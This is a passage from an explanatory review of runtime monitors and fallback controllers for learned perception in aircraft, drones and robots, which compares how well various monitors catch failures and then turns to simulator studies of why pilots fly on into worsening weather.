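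Successive images from a trip aren't independent, so Sinha and colleagues take only one score from each failed calibration run, when the perception error first exceeds the tolerance. The resulting miss rate applies to whole trips on which perception fails.

The method needs at least 19 recorded failures to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, and at least 999 to guarantee at most 0.1%. With fewer, the monitor can meet its target only by always raising the alarm. The aviation limit for a precision approach, described earlier, allows misleading guidance without an alert about once in 2.9 million approaches. A monitor that misses 5% of failures would meet that limit only if perception failed on fewer than one approach in 145,000.

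### The taxiing and drone tests

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete method in a flight simulator, on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The network had learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, and the researchers then exposed it to conditions such as rain and snow. In a demonstration without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

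The fallback was to brake to a stop, which requires knowing only the aircraft's speed. For the anomaly score, the researchers trained a second network to compress and redraw clear-morning images, and measured how badly it redrew each new image. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a permitted miss rate as low as 5%.

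With an overall risk limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs that the fallback interrupted, the aircraft would otherwise have left it. The remaining stops were unnecessary in hindsight, partly because a perception error can exceed the tolerance without causing harm.

The drone tests were also simulated, and the researchers gave the drone a perfect monitor, so the tests show only the value of the planning. In one test, the drone's vision failed during landing. An ordinary controller that assumed reliable vision crashed the drone, while the new one aborted the landing and climbed away.

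In the other test, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It slowed down near the road and crossed only after it had found a fallback plan that reached the far side. A comparison controller flew normally and looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed. By then it had no safe option left, and the drone came down on the road.

### Fallbacks for places nobody planned for

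Sinha and colleagues' drone needs someone to tell it where it can land. Later researchers have used large AI models to make fallbacks more flexible. One system, AESOP, compares the current scene with past experience and uses a language model to select a fallback strategy, according to the review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, which finds the landing sites itself. While the drone is flying normally, a model that understands images picks out possible sites, such as empty flat roofs, and a language model lists dangers to avoid, such as people or high temperatures. On the researchers' drone, finding sites took about 6 seconds and listing dangers took between 4 and 16 seconds, depending on the model. FORTRESS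 stores these answers in advance so that after an alarm it only has to plan a path, which took 1.28 seconds on average.

That is fast enough for a drone that can hover. If the car in the time budget example needed an extra 1.28 seconds before braking, its top safe speed would fall from 20 m/s to under 16 m/s.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe plans for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. A planner adapted from AESOP flew close to hazards such as a rooftop party, while one that stayed away from every object often found no route. FORTRESS does better because it compares a scene's description with each listed danger, so it can accept a ladder but avoid a ladder with a person on it.

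These comparisons are less dependable than the landing results suggest. Ganai and colleagues tried several text models for them, and the best one was different for boats, cars and a walking robot. The model that was 97% accurate on invented boat scenes was only 73% accurate on data from the real robot. Without failure data from a new setting, a designer would struggle to choose a model.

FORTRESS also needs working cameras and depth sensors to carry out its fallback, and it assumes that a separate monitor triggers it. If ice covers the lens, a drone still needs a fallback that works without the camera, such as Sinha and colleagues' plan.

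*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on when to switch to the fallback. The normal controller can be as aggressive as its designers like and runs without interference until the switch. The proof covers a "tube" of states around the fallback's intended path. If the vehicle switches inside the tube, its distance from that path shrinks at least exponentially. At a rate of 0.5 per second, for example, 37% would remain after two seconds and 14% after four. The controller predicts when the vehicle will leave the tube and schedules the switch before then.

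The researchers tested the fallback on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly brought the car back from the limit of its grip. Rain is a demanding test because tyre models are least accurate when the tyres are about to slide. But the controller still needs a trustworthy estimate of position and speed to determine where the car is relative to the tube.

### What the proofs leave out

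Conformal prediction assumes that the failures in the calibration data resemble those the vehicle will meet. Sinha and colleagues add any mismatch to their bound on the miss rate as the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With 99 recorded failures and a 5% target, a distance of 0.2 raises that bound from 6% to 26%. Nobody can calculate this distance for future weather.

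The taxiing test avoided the problem by drawing its calibration and test runs from the same mixture of simulated weather. The researchers also knew the aircraft's true position, which they needed to identify the failures. Outside a simulator, an engineer would need a second, more accurate positioning system during calibration.

The proofs also assume that one fault won't disable several parts at once. Suppose the main controller and the fallback each fail on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. But if 1% of the main controller's failures also disable the fallback, both fail on about one trip in 91,000, which is 11 times as often.

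*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that two copies of the same component remain vulnerable to correlated faults and to errors in their shared design, which are common in learned components. It recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Even then, the components can fail together if they share a power supply or fly through the same ice, as happened in some accidents. In ASTM's design, the monitor and the fallback both get their data from the input manager, so a wrong value that passes the input manager's checks can affect both.

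Some places have no safe fallback. Sinha and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the vehicle starts with a workable fallback plan, and the controller keeps it from going anywhere that would leave it without one. If the road in the drone test had been too wide to clear without vision, the drone would have waited at the edge indefinitely. A car following the same rule would not enter a long tunnel with no hard shoulder, unless its designers counted stopping in the lane as safe.

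The designers have to decide which states count as safe, because the proof accepts whatever recovery set they define. In the taxiing test, an aircraft stopped on the runway counted as safe, but at a working airport another aircraft might be about to land there.

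## Experiments on detecting degraded perception in learned controllers

A fallback plan is useful only if a monitor triggers it in time. Sinha and colleagues gave their simulated drone a perfect monitor, but real monitors miss failures and raise false alarms. Several groups have measured how often these errors occur, mostly in systems where cameras guide robots or landing aircraft.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they check:

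- An operating-conditions monitor compares quantities such as height, speed or position with the limits of the operational design domain. It usually relies on sensors other than the one that feeds the model.
- A novelty monitor examines the model's input before the model processes it, and measures how far that input lies from the training data.
- A behaviour monitor examines the model's internal values or its output for signs of an error.

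Road signs show why a vehicle might need a position check, a novelty monitor and a behaviour monitor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* points out that a Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. The model may also have failed to learn a common sign despite having plenty of pictures. A position check would catch the Chinese sign, because the car would have to be in China to see it, and a novelty monitor might flag the rare European one. The common sign looks normal, so only a behaviour monitor has a chance of catching that error.

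### Checking the operating conditions

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight test of a monitor for operating conditions. The team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew a drone as a stand-in for an air taxi. An image model checked the landing pad for people, represented by mannequins, so that the aircraft could abort the landing if anyone was there.

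The operating domain covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 m/s, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, and a fixed area of the airfield. The monitor checked height, for example, by subtracting the ground level on a terrain map from the altitude given by satellite navigation. None of these checks used the camera, so a camera fault couldn't affect them.

The drone made 12 flights, several of them deliberately outside the operating domain, at heights of up to 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The researchers labelled 587 of the images by hand. Across these images, 74% of the model's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. On only the images taken inside the operating domain, 96% of its detections were correct, and it found 87% of the mannequins.

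The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary service, where a drone seldom flies so far outside its limits. Even inside the domain, the model missed about one mannequin in eight. The monitor was also not connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested whether it sorted images well, but not how the aircraft would respond to an alarm.

Simple rules like these are easy to verify, but they cover only what the designers thought to measure. On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so it met the height, speed and camera limits even though its view was badly degraded.

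### Measuring distance from the training data

A novelty monitor can detect the tape. Torens and colleagues measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its grey levels are) and share of pixels that lie on edges. The tape hardly changed the first three, but the edge share was at most 0.01 with the tape on and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would separate the two sets of images perfectly.

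Engineers set such limits in advance by calculating the same numbers for every training image and marking the extremes, say the outermost 1%, as unfamiliar. Checking each number separately misses unusual combinations, such as a common brightness and a common edge share that rarely occur together. The DLR team therefore also used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a combination is from the average while accounting for how the numbers usually vary together.

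Because the monitor uses no information about the model, it is easy to build but can't identify which unfamiliar images the model would handle well.

### Checking the model's own behaviour

Behaviour monitors are more varied. Some reject answers with a low confidence score, and others compare the answers of several models. Dario and colleagues used a "box" monitor. They recorded the values in the network's last internal layer whenever it correctly detected a runway in training, then grouped similar sets of values. Each group's box is a permitted range for each value. The monitor raises an alarm if the values for a new detection fall outside every box.

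Another approach checks the output against known facts about the world. Satellite navigation receivers have long used a method called RAIM, short for receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether all their signals agree on one position, and a faulty signal usually won't fit. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to runway corners:

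1. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway in the camera image and estimates how accurate each mark is.
2. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those marks, given the runway's known size and shape.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear from that position, and measures the mismatch with the network's marks, counting a mismatch more heavily where the network claimed high accuracy.
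4. If the total mismatch is too large, it rejects the whole set of marks.

The check works because four corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation need only six numbers, which leaves two coordinates that can be inconsistent with the rest. If the accuracy estimates are right, the total mismatch follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so a threshold of 9.2 gives false alarms on 1% of good images and a threshold of 18.4 on 0.01%.

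In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The researchers then introduced a 184-metre error into the marks in their validation images, and the resulting mismatch scores were clearly separate from the normal ones. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind and size of error.

The check can't detect errors that shift all the corners consistently. If the network marked an identical parallel runway, the corners would fit perfectly and the aircraft would line up with the wrong runway without an alarm. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which about 64% of the images show parallel runways, and they had to paint a small coloured square on each of those images to tell their network which runway to use.

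A 2026 monitor examines a neural network's internal values instead of its output. Its developers broke these values down into 512 recurring patterns and compared how often each occurred in images from four sources, such as a flight simulator and satellite maps. A pattern that is about equally common in all four sources probably reflects the runway itself, while a pattern concentrated in one source probably reflects that source's visual style. The monitor accepts a result only if enough of the patterns it relies on are present, and most of those turned out to be runway patterns.

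The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 at telling images with a runway from images without one, using just 34 of the patterns. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An approach in fog would be a harder test because the runway would be visible but faint.

### The three types compared on runway images

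Dario and colleagues ran one monitor of each type on the same task, finding the runway in an image taken during landing. The operating-conditions monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were normal for an approach. The novelty monitor used the four image measurements from the DLR work, and the behaviour monitor used boxes. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the model's training data, and the model made errors on 20.2% of the images.

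The table gives the results per 100 images. The last column follows from the others.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of alarms that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Novelty | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Behaviour | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

The model is wrong on 20% of the images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be right to do so 20% of the time. The operating-conditions and novelty monitors were therefore barely better than chance at finding errors on these images. Together, the three monitors caught about half the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct results. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

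Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that rejected images randomly and independently at the same rates would have caught 8.6 errors per 100 images, and the real monitors caught 9.7.

The novelty monitor did much better when the researchers deliberately degraded the images. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected every one. But it also rejected 95% of images in the heaviest artificial fog, although the model was right on 71% of them. A car or aircraft with this monitor would lose the use of its vision system in fog where the model was usually right.

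Failing to reject degraded images is more dangerous than rejecting usable ones. Medium blur, like that of frosted glass, nearly doubled the model's error rate to 39%, yet the novelty monitor rejected 19% of images, the same share as with no blur. This kind of blur probably leaves the four measurements largely unchanged.

The behaviour monitor caught few of the errors that noise caused. Under the heaviest noise, it caught only about 5 of the 82 errors per 100 images, probably in part because it examines detections, and a model that finds no runway produces none. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the novelty monitor first and using the behaviour monitor on the images that pass. They also say that monitors that reject so many good results aren't ready for safety-critical use.

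### Unusual images that do no harm

The fog result reflects a general problem with measuring novelty. A robot that has only worked in a white kitchen may work equally well in a green one, even though every image is new to it. It may also drop a cup in the familiar white kitchen because its grip is a centimetre off. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, make the general point that novelty is only a rough guide to whether a robot will fail at its task, which is what matters.

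Researchers had already begun to look beyond single images. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2024), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, a reprinted abstract of their 2023 article, describe monitors that combine diagnostic information from across a perception system to identify which part has failed. They recreated realistic faults in a driving simulator running Baidu's Apollo self-driving software. Their monitors outperformed the alternatives, might have prevented accidents, and needed almost no extra computing.

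Sentinel, a monitor for robots, looks for erratic or stalled behaviour rather than novelty. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes its two parts, one of which detects erratic behaviour by comparing successive plans. The robot's policy, the learned program that chooses its movements, plans a short sequence, carries out the first few movements and then plans again, so each plan overlaps with the next. If one plan takes the robot to the left of an obstacle and the next takes it to the right, the overlapping parts differ.

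Some disagreement between successive plans is harmless, because the policy chooses partly at random among good options. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of plans each time and compares it statistically with the previous batch. It adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level that only 5% of successful runs reached, a threshold justified by conformal prediction.

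A robot that stands still can have consistent plans, so the other part checks for a lack of progress. It sends a large vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, video of the robot, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and uses the model to determine whether the robot is failing.

In a simulated test, two robots closed boxes whose sizes differed from those in training. The policy succeeded in 41% of these runs, but three monitors based on image novelty flagged every successful run as a failure. Sentinel's plan comparison flagged 7% of the successful runs and detected 99% of the failures. With familiar boxes, the policy failed in 9% of runs. One of the novelty monitors detected a quarter of those failures, and the other two detected all of them.

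The plan comparison caught only 44% of failures in tests where robots mostly stalled or drifted off. Adding the video check raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, the full system caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Ten failures is a small sample, since a monitor that catches only 74% of failures would still catch all ten about one time in 20.

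### Early warnings inside a robot model

OpenVLA is a seven-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Mahato and Ren tested it in a simulator, covering part of every image with a black rectangle and leaving everything else unchanged. OpenVLA completed 57 of 100 attempts with a clear view and 17 of 100 with the rectangle. It has no built-in rule for stopping when its view is blocked, so it kept moving the arm.

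They then recorded the model's internal values at every step and trained a simple classifier on them to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. When they tested it on the last 15 steps before each failure, its AUROC was 0.972. A simpler monitor, which shook the image slightly and checked whether the chosen movements changed, scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

The high score may partly reflect the classifier recognising situations it had seen before, because the test runs had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training runs. When the researchers shifted the camera image about instead of blocking it, the same classifier scored only 0.689.

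Changing the colours of the images caused no failures in 100 attempts. This result is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on unaltered images, so it is only weak evidence that this is another harmless change.

Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold so that 5% of steps with a clear view exceeded it. Two steps in a row above the threshold started a warning, which lasted three steps and was followed by a five-step break. On the same clear-view attempts that they had used to set the threshold, the monitor still issued an average of 3.3 warnings per attempt. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails with a clear view too.

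Further tests let the warnings control the robot. In one, the robot paused during each warning. When a rectangle blocked its view, it received about ten warnings per attempt and resumed after each pause with the rectangle still in the way. In another, the first warning ended the attempt, which happened in about 91 of 100 blocked attempts. Since 17 of 100 had succeeded without the monitor, this rule probably ended at least eight attempts that would have succeeded.

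Mahato and Ren call both versions exploratory and give no task success rates for either. Neither version included a real fallback. A pause can help if the obstruction is temporary, such as a passing hand, but not if the lens is dirty.

### Why a good score can still mean mostly false alarms

The share of alarms that are justified depends on how common failures are, which AUROC doesn't take into account. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.97 can catch about 85% of bad images while raising false alarms on 5% of good ones, if its scores for good and bad images follow bell curves of the same width.

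Engineers often test monitors on sets in which half the images are degraded. In a test set of 100,000 images, a monitor that flags 85% of degraded images and 5% of good ones raises 42,500 correct alarms and 2,500 false ones, so 94% of its alarms are correct. In service, perhaps one image in 1,000 is degraded. Out of 100,000 images, the same monitor then flags 85 of the 100 degraded ones and 4,995 good ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

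The engineer could raise the threshold until half the alarms were justified, but the monitor would then catch only about 18% of the bad images.

The same effect appears in the OpenVLA results. Mahato and Ren also report an AUPRC of 0.352. The AUPRC is roughly the share of alarms that are justified, averaged over all thresholds, so on average about a third of the flagged steps were among the last 15 before a failure. This figure includes only failed attempts. Adding successful attempts would add steps on which every alarm is false.

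A detector can be acceptable even when only a small share of its alarms are justified if each alarm causes little disruption, such as a drone hovering to take a second look at a landing pad.

### What EASA asks of a monitor

The European aviation regulator, EASA, calls for all three types of monitor in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Under the objectives that Torens and colleagues quote, a system must be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within specified limits in range and distribution, which covers operating conditions and novelty. It must also monitor whether its outputs stay within limits on performance and confidence. In their 2026 paper, Valentin and colleagues read the guidance as also requiring a check on the model's internal representation of the situation, which their pattern monitor is designed to provide.

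Under the guidance, the system should also warn its user of unsafe operating conditions early enough for the user to act, and it should record the data needed to explain its behaviour afterwards. If these measures leave too much risk, the applicant must add a separate layer of protection. One expected solution is to switch off the learned component and hand control to a conventional backup.

Torens and colleagues ask whether the learned component may switch on again after being switched off. If not, one false alarm disables it for the rest of the flight, and a monitor like those in the runway comparison would disable it almost immediately. If reactivation is allowed, designers have to prevent the system from switching rapidly back and forth. The objectives they quote set no maximum rate for missed detections or false alarms, so developers have to justify their own limits.

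EASA is now turning such guidance into rules, and has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. It published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026.

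### Whether the alarm comes in time

Most of these experiments can't show how a monitor would perform in real bad weather, because the researchers chose the faults and usually created them in software. Dario and colleagues had real footage in their dataset but didn't test on it, because they had trained their model only on synthetic images. The DLR flights used a real camera, but they simulated the fault with tape on the lens, which blurs the image uniformly and permanently, whereas raindrops move and glare comes and goes as the aircraft turns.

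Even less is known about timing. The runway comparison judged each image separately, so it measured no delay at all.

Agia reports that, in failed runs of the test with familiar boxes, the plan comparison raised its alarm after an average of 7.2 seconds and the video check after 21.2 seconds. These times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how long the robot had been failing before each alarm. Agia states that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them. Sentinel's video check waited an average of 14 seconds for each answer from GPT-4o. That may be fast enough for a robot that has stalled in front of a box, but a car at 20 m/s would travel 280 metres in that time.

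The OpenVLA warnings seem to come much earlier, with an average lead time of 182 steps before failure when the robot paused at each warning. But the monitor issued about ten warnings per attempt, so the first would often come early even if the warnings were random. Mahato and Ren also recorded the time limit as the moment of failure when an attempt failed without a recognisable mistake, such as dropping an object. In those attempts, the robot may have lost its last chance to recover long before the time limit.

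## Simulator experiments with pilots in worsening weather

A pilot flying by outside view must notice when the view is no longer good enough, a job that a runtime monitor does for a learned controller. Many pilots notice but continue anyway. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT) on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision* (Parmar and Thomas, 2020) describes this as plan continuation error, in which pilots often follow the original flight plan even after receiving information that calls for a new one. Psychologists have used simulators since the 1990s to test two rival explanations for this behaviour.

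### Misjudgement or motive

One explanation, which researchers call the situation assessment hypothesis, is that pilots misjudge the weather and would turn back if they knew how bad it was. Visibility usually falls gradually, and a pilot who has mostly flown on fine days may not realise that it has dropped below the legal minimum.

The other explanation is that pilots see the bad weather but continue because of what they have invested or stand to lose. The best-known version is the sunk cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because of time or money already spent on it that can't be recovered. A pilot near the end of a trip has spent more on it than one who has just taken off, so should be more reluctant to give up. O'Hare and Owen found in *Cross-Country VFR Accidents* that weather-related crashes in New Zealand happened further into flights than other crashes, which fits this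 idea.

Coyne (2004), in *Crisp and Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory and Pilot Weather Judgment*, connects the two explanations to signal detection theory, which treats an observer's ability to distinguish two conditions separately from how much evidence they need before reporting one. A pilot who misjudges the weather resembles a monitor with a low AUROC, while one who knowingly continues resembles a good monitor with its alarm threshold set too high. Better weather information would help the first pilot but not the second, who already knows the weather is bad.

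If pilots continue because they misjudge the weather, those who continue should rate it more favourably than those who turn back. If they continue because of sunk cost, they should do so more often when the weather worsens late in the flight.

### Framing a diversion as a loss

People tend to be cautious about gains and to gamble when facing losses. In surveys by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, which Coyne recounts, over 80% of people preferred a certain $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $250 on average. Only 13% preferred a certain loss of $750 to a 75% chance of losing $1,000, although the average loss is the same. A pilot who thinks of a diversion as a certain loss of time and fuel might therefore gamble by flying on into worsening weather.

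O'Hare and Smitheram tested this in 1995 using written information rather than a flying task. According to Coyne, pilots worked through identical weather scenarios, consulting weather reports, maps and aircraft data at several points along a route, and then chose whether to continue. For one group, the wording took the departure airport as the starting point and reminded the pilots of the time and money they had spent so far. In that group 33% diverted, compared with 75% in the group whose wording started from the current position.

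That is a large effect, but the weather in the scenarios worsened only to "marginal" visual conditions, so continuing was still legal. The pilots also read about the weather instead of looking at it, so they could not misjudge it by eye. *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather* (Wiegmann and Goh, 2000) reports that the effect did not appear when pilots framed the choice themselves. The experiment shows that wording can influence the decision, but it is much weaker evidence that pilots in the air continue because they see diverting as a loss.

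### What pilots thought they could see

American rules differ by type of airspace, but visual flight generally requires visibility of at least 3 miles and a cloud ceiling of at least 1,000 feet. The ceiling is the height above the ground of the lowest cloud layer that covers most or all of the sky.

Wiegmann and Goh tested 32 pilots without instrument ratings (the qualification for flying by instruments alone) in a desktop simulator. All came from the University of Illinois training programme, and 20 still held student certificates. Each flew a simulated solo flight of about 85 nautical miles. After 45 minutes, the visibility fell from 5 miles to 2 and the ceiling from 5,000 feet above sea level to 1,500, below the minimums for visual flight. Pilots who wanted to divert had five minutes to flip a switch. The researchers then blanked the screen and asked all the pilots to estimate the weather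 they had just flown in.

Twenty-two pilots continued and ten diverted. The diverters' visibility estimates had an average error of zero, whereas the pilots who continued overestimated visibility by an average of 1.41 nautical miles. On average, the pilots who continued thought they could see about three and a half miles, which is above the legal minimum of 3 miles. But their estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.05 nautical miles. If the errors followed a bell curve, roughly a third of these pilots put the visibility below the minimum and flew on anyway, so misjudgement would explain most but not all of the decisions to continue.

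Both groups overestimated the ceiling by about 2,200 feet, so errors about cloud height don't explain why some pilots diverted and others didn't.

Pilots' visibility estimates, ratings of their own skill, and reports of how often they took risks together predicted their choices with 87.1% accuracy, but predicting that everyone would continue would have been right 69% of the time. The accuracy may also be lower for other pilots, because Wiegmann and Goh chose the candidate measures for differing between pilots who continued and those who didn't in the same data, and they don't report testing the prediction on new pilots.

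The pilots who continued rated their own skill higher than the others did (4.64 against 4.25 on a seven-point scale), although they had no more flying experience. They also tended to say they took risks less often. Wiegmann and Goh conclude that overconfidence and misjudged visibility both contribute to the decision to continue. Since every pilot met the weather at the same point, the experiment couldn't test for a sunk-cost effect.

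The visibility question has a serious weakness, because pilots answered it after deciding whether to continue. A pilot who has just flown on for five minutes has a reason to remember the view as acceptable, so the decision could have caused the optimistic estimates instead of resulting from them. The researchers also asked before the flight how likely weather was to be the cause of an accident, and the decision can't have affected those answers. The pilots who later diverted put the chance at 50% on average, compared with 34% among those who continued.

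### Clear air under low cloud

Coyne's own experiment avoids the timing problem, because his pilots had no flight to continue. He showed 24 general aviation pilots simulated views from an aircraft at 2,400 feet, with the cloud base at four heights between 400 and 4,500 feet and the visibility at four distances between 2 and 10 miles. For each view, they judged whether conditions were visual or instrument and estimated the ceiling and visibility.

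The pilots recognised instrument conditions about 82% of the time and raised false alarms on about 11% of the views with visual conditions. They were much worse at estimating the ceiling in feet. When it was below the 1,000-foot limit, they gave an estimate below the limit only about a third of the time. The set-up may explain part of this, since at the two lowest cloud heights the simulated aircraft was above the cloud, which made the cloud base hard to judge. Still, these pilots had nothing to gain from an optimistic answer, so motive can't explain their errors.

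Pilots also judged a low ceiling to be higher when visibility was good, and the ceiling influenced their visibility estimates in a similar way. *Pilot Weather Assessment* (Coyne, Baldwin and Latorella, 2008), a published account of the work, adds that pilots with instrument ratings were no better at judging ceilings than those without, and were worse at judging visibility.

This matters because the legal minimums for ceiling and visibility are separate. Ten miles of visibility doesn't make a 400-foot ceiling legal, and clear air under low cloud may tempt a pilot to fly toward rising ground. Pilots seem to trade the two off even when they know the exact figures. In earlier FAA research that Coyne reviews, pilots read combinations of ceiling, visibility and rain or snow and rated how comfortable they would be flying in them. Their ratings had correlations above 0.8 with the sum or the product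 of the three, so a good value for one could make up for a bad value for another.

### Whether distance flown makes pilots press on

Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, tested the sunk cost effect by varying how far pilots had flown before the weather worsened. Coyne reports that 36 pilots, 25 of them with instrument ratings, set off on a simulated 120-nautical-mile trip, and the weather began to deteriorate after either 30 or 90 miles. The destination couldn't accept instrument landings, so even the pilots with instrument ratings should have turned back.

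All but one of the pilots eventually diverted, and that one crashed the simulated aircraft. Pilots who met the weather early flew a median of 5.94 nautical miles into it before diverting, while those who met it late flew 2.75. A sunk-cost effect would have made the late group fly farther. The early group also gave more optimistic estimates of the weather, so Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that misjudging the weather was at least part of the reason pilots flew on.

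Coyne lists several other possible reasons for the difference. The early group had only just read the forecast and may have trusted it over the view ahead. The late group had flown through a long stretch of steady weather, so a change would stand out. The early group also had the departure airport close behind them, which made it less risky to take a look before deciding. This last reason would explain the difference without misjudgement or sunk cost, since waiting was also the better choice in the worked example of waiting for a better view, provided a late abort was still fairly safe. The difference was also small in practice, at 2.86 minutes against 1.48.

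Two decades later, *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024) reported evidence for sunk cost. Thirty-six licensed pilots each flew two simulated flights. In one, the weather worsened along a coast, tempting them to fly low beneath the cloud ("scud running"). In the other, a layer of cloud formed below the aircraft as it crossed a mountain range. Pilots broke the visual flight rules in 42% of flights. Pilots who had already flown further were more likely to continue in the coastal scenario, but the paper reports no such effect in the mountain scenario.

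These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. In the 2002 experiment, nearly all the pilots turned back, and the researchers measured how long they took to do so. The 2024 experiment recorded whether pilots continued or gave up. A pilot who flew on for three minutes before turning back would lengthen the delay in the first experiment but would probably count as giving up in the second. Pilots may well spend longer assessing the weather early in a trip and also be more likely to continue to their destination when they are close to it.

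The scenarios also differed, and a desire to arrive has more influence when arriving looks possible. The 2002 weather seems to have left little hope of arriving, since the only pilot who kept going crashed. Along a coast, there may be a strip of clear air under the cloud, and a pilot close to the destination can hope that it lasts long enough.

In the 2002 study, pilots with more flying experience turned back sooner, and hours flown in the previous 90 days were the best predictor. But in the 2024 study, the pilots who continued tended to be more active and better qualified, and they tolerated more risk. Experience could plausibly have both effects, by helping pilots recognise trouble and by making them more confident of handling it. The 2002 data give only limited support to the idea that it helps them recognise trouble, since Coyne notes that experience had no significant relationship with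 how accurately those pilots estimated the ceiling or the visibility.

Chance may explain some of the disagreement. If 30% of pilots continued after a short flight and 54% after a long one, an experiment with 18 pilots in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time.

Even a clear effect of distance wouldn't prove that sunk cost was responsible, because a pilot who has flown further has usually spent more on the trip but also has less bad weather left to cross. Under the mission abort policy described earlier, a drone also stops aborting near the end of a mission, although the calculation doesn't include anything already spent. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the distance flown while keeping the distance remaining the same.

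The 2002 result mainly concerns how quickly pilots turn back, so it doesn't rule out a sunk-cost effect. The 2024 result is better evidence about whether pilots continue to their destination, but the effect appeared in only one of two scenarios, which is weak support for a general rule.

### Paying pilots to arrive

Saxton (2008), in *The Influence of Motivation and Investment on the Length of Time*, varied the pilots' motives directly. Forty instrument-rated pilots, students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University with an average age of 21, flew a simulated Cessna to deliver a liver to a patient in Gainesville, Florida. The flight was meant to take 42 minutes. Everyone received $25 for taking part, and half could earn another $20 by reaching Gainesville. The weather began to worsen after either 12 or 30 minutes.

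The table shows how many minutes, on average, the pilots flew on after that point. Saxton capped each flight at 15 minutes.

| | Weather worsened at 12 minutes | Weather worsened at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $20 bonus for arriving | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| No bonus | 7.6 | 8.6 |

The pilots who had a bonus and met the weather late turned back soonest, although they should have flown on longest if sunk cost and money worked together. The bonus had a statistically significant effect only when the weather came early, and neither the bonus nor the timing had a significant effect overall.

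Saxton takes this as support for the misjudgement explanation, suggesting that pilots who had recently read a good forecast were slow to revise it. But among the pilots who met the weather early, all of whom had read the same forecast equally recently, those with a bonus flew on for about five minutes longer. A more natural conclusion is that the money affected how much risk they would accept. However, each group had only ten pilots, and Saxton had to adjust for considerable differences between the groups in experience with modern cockpits.

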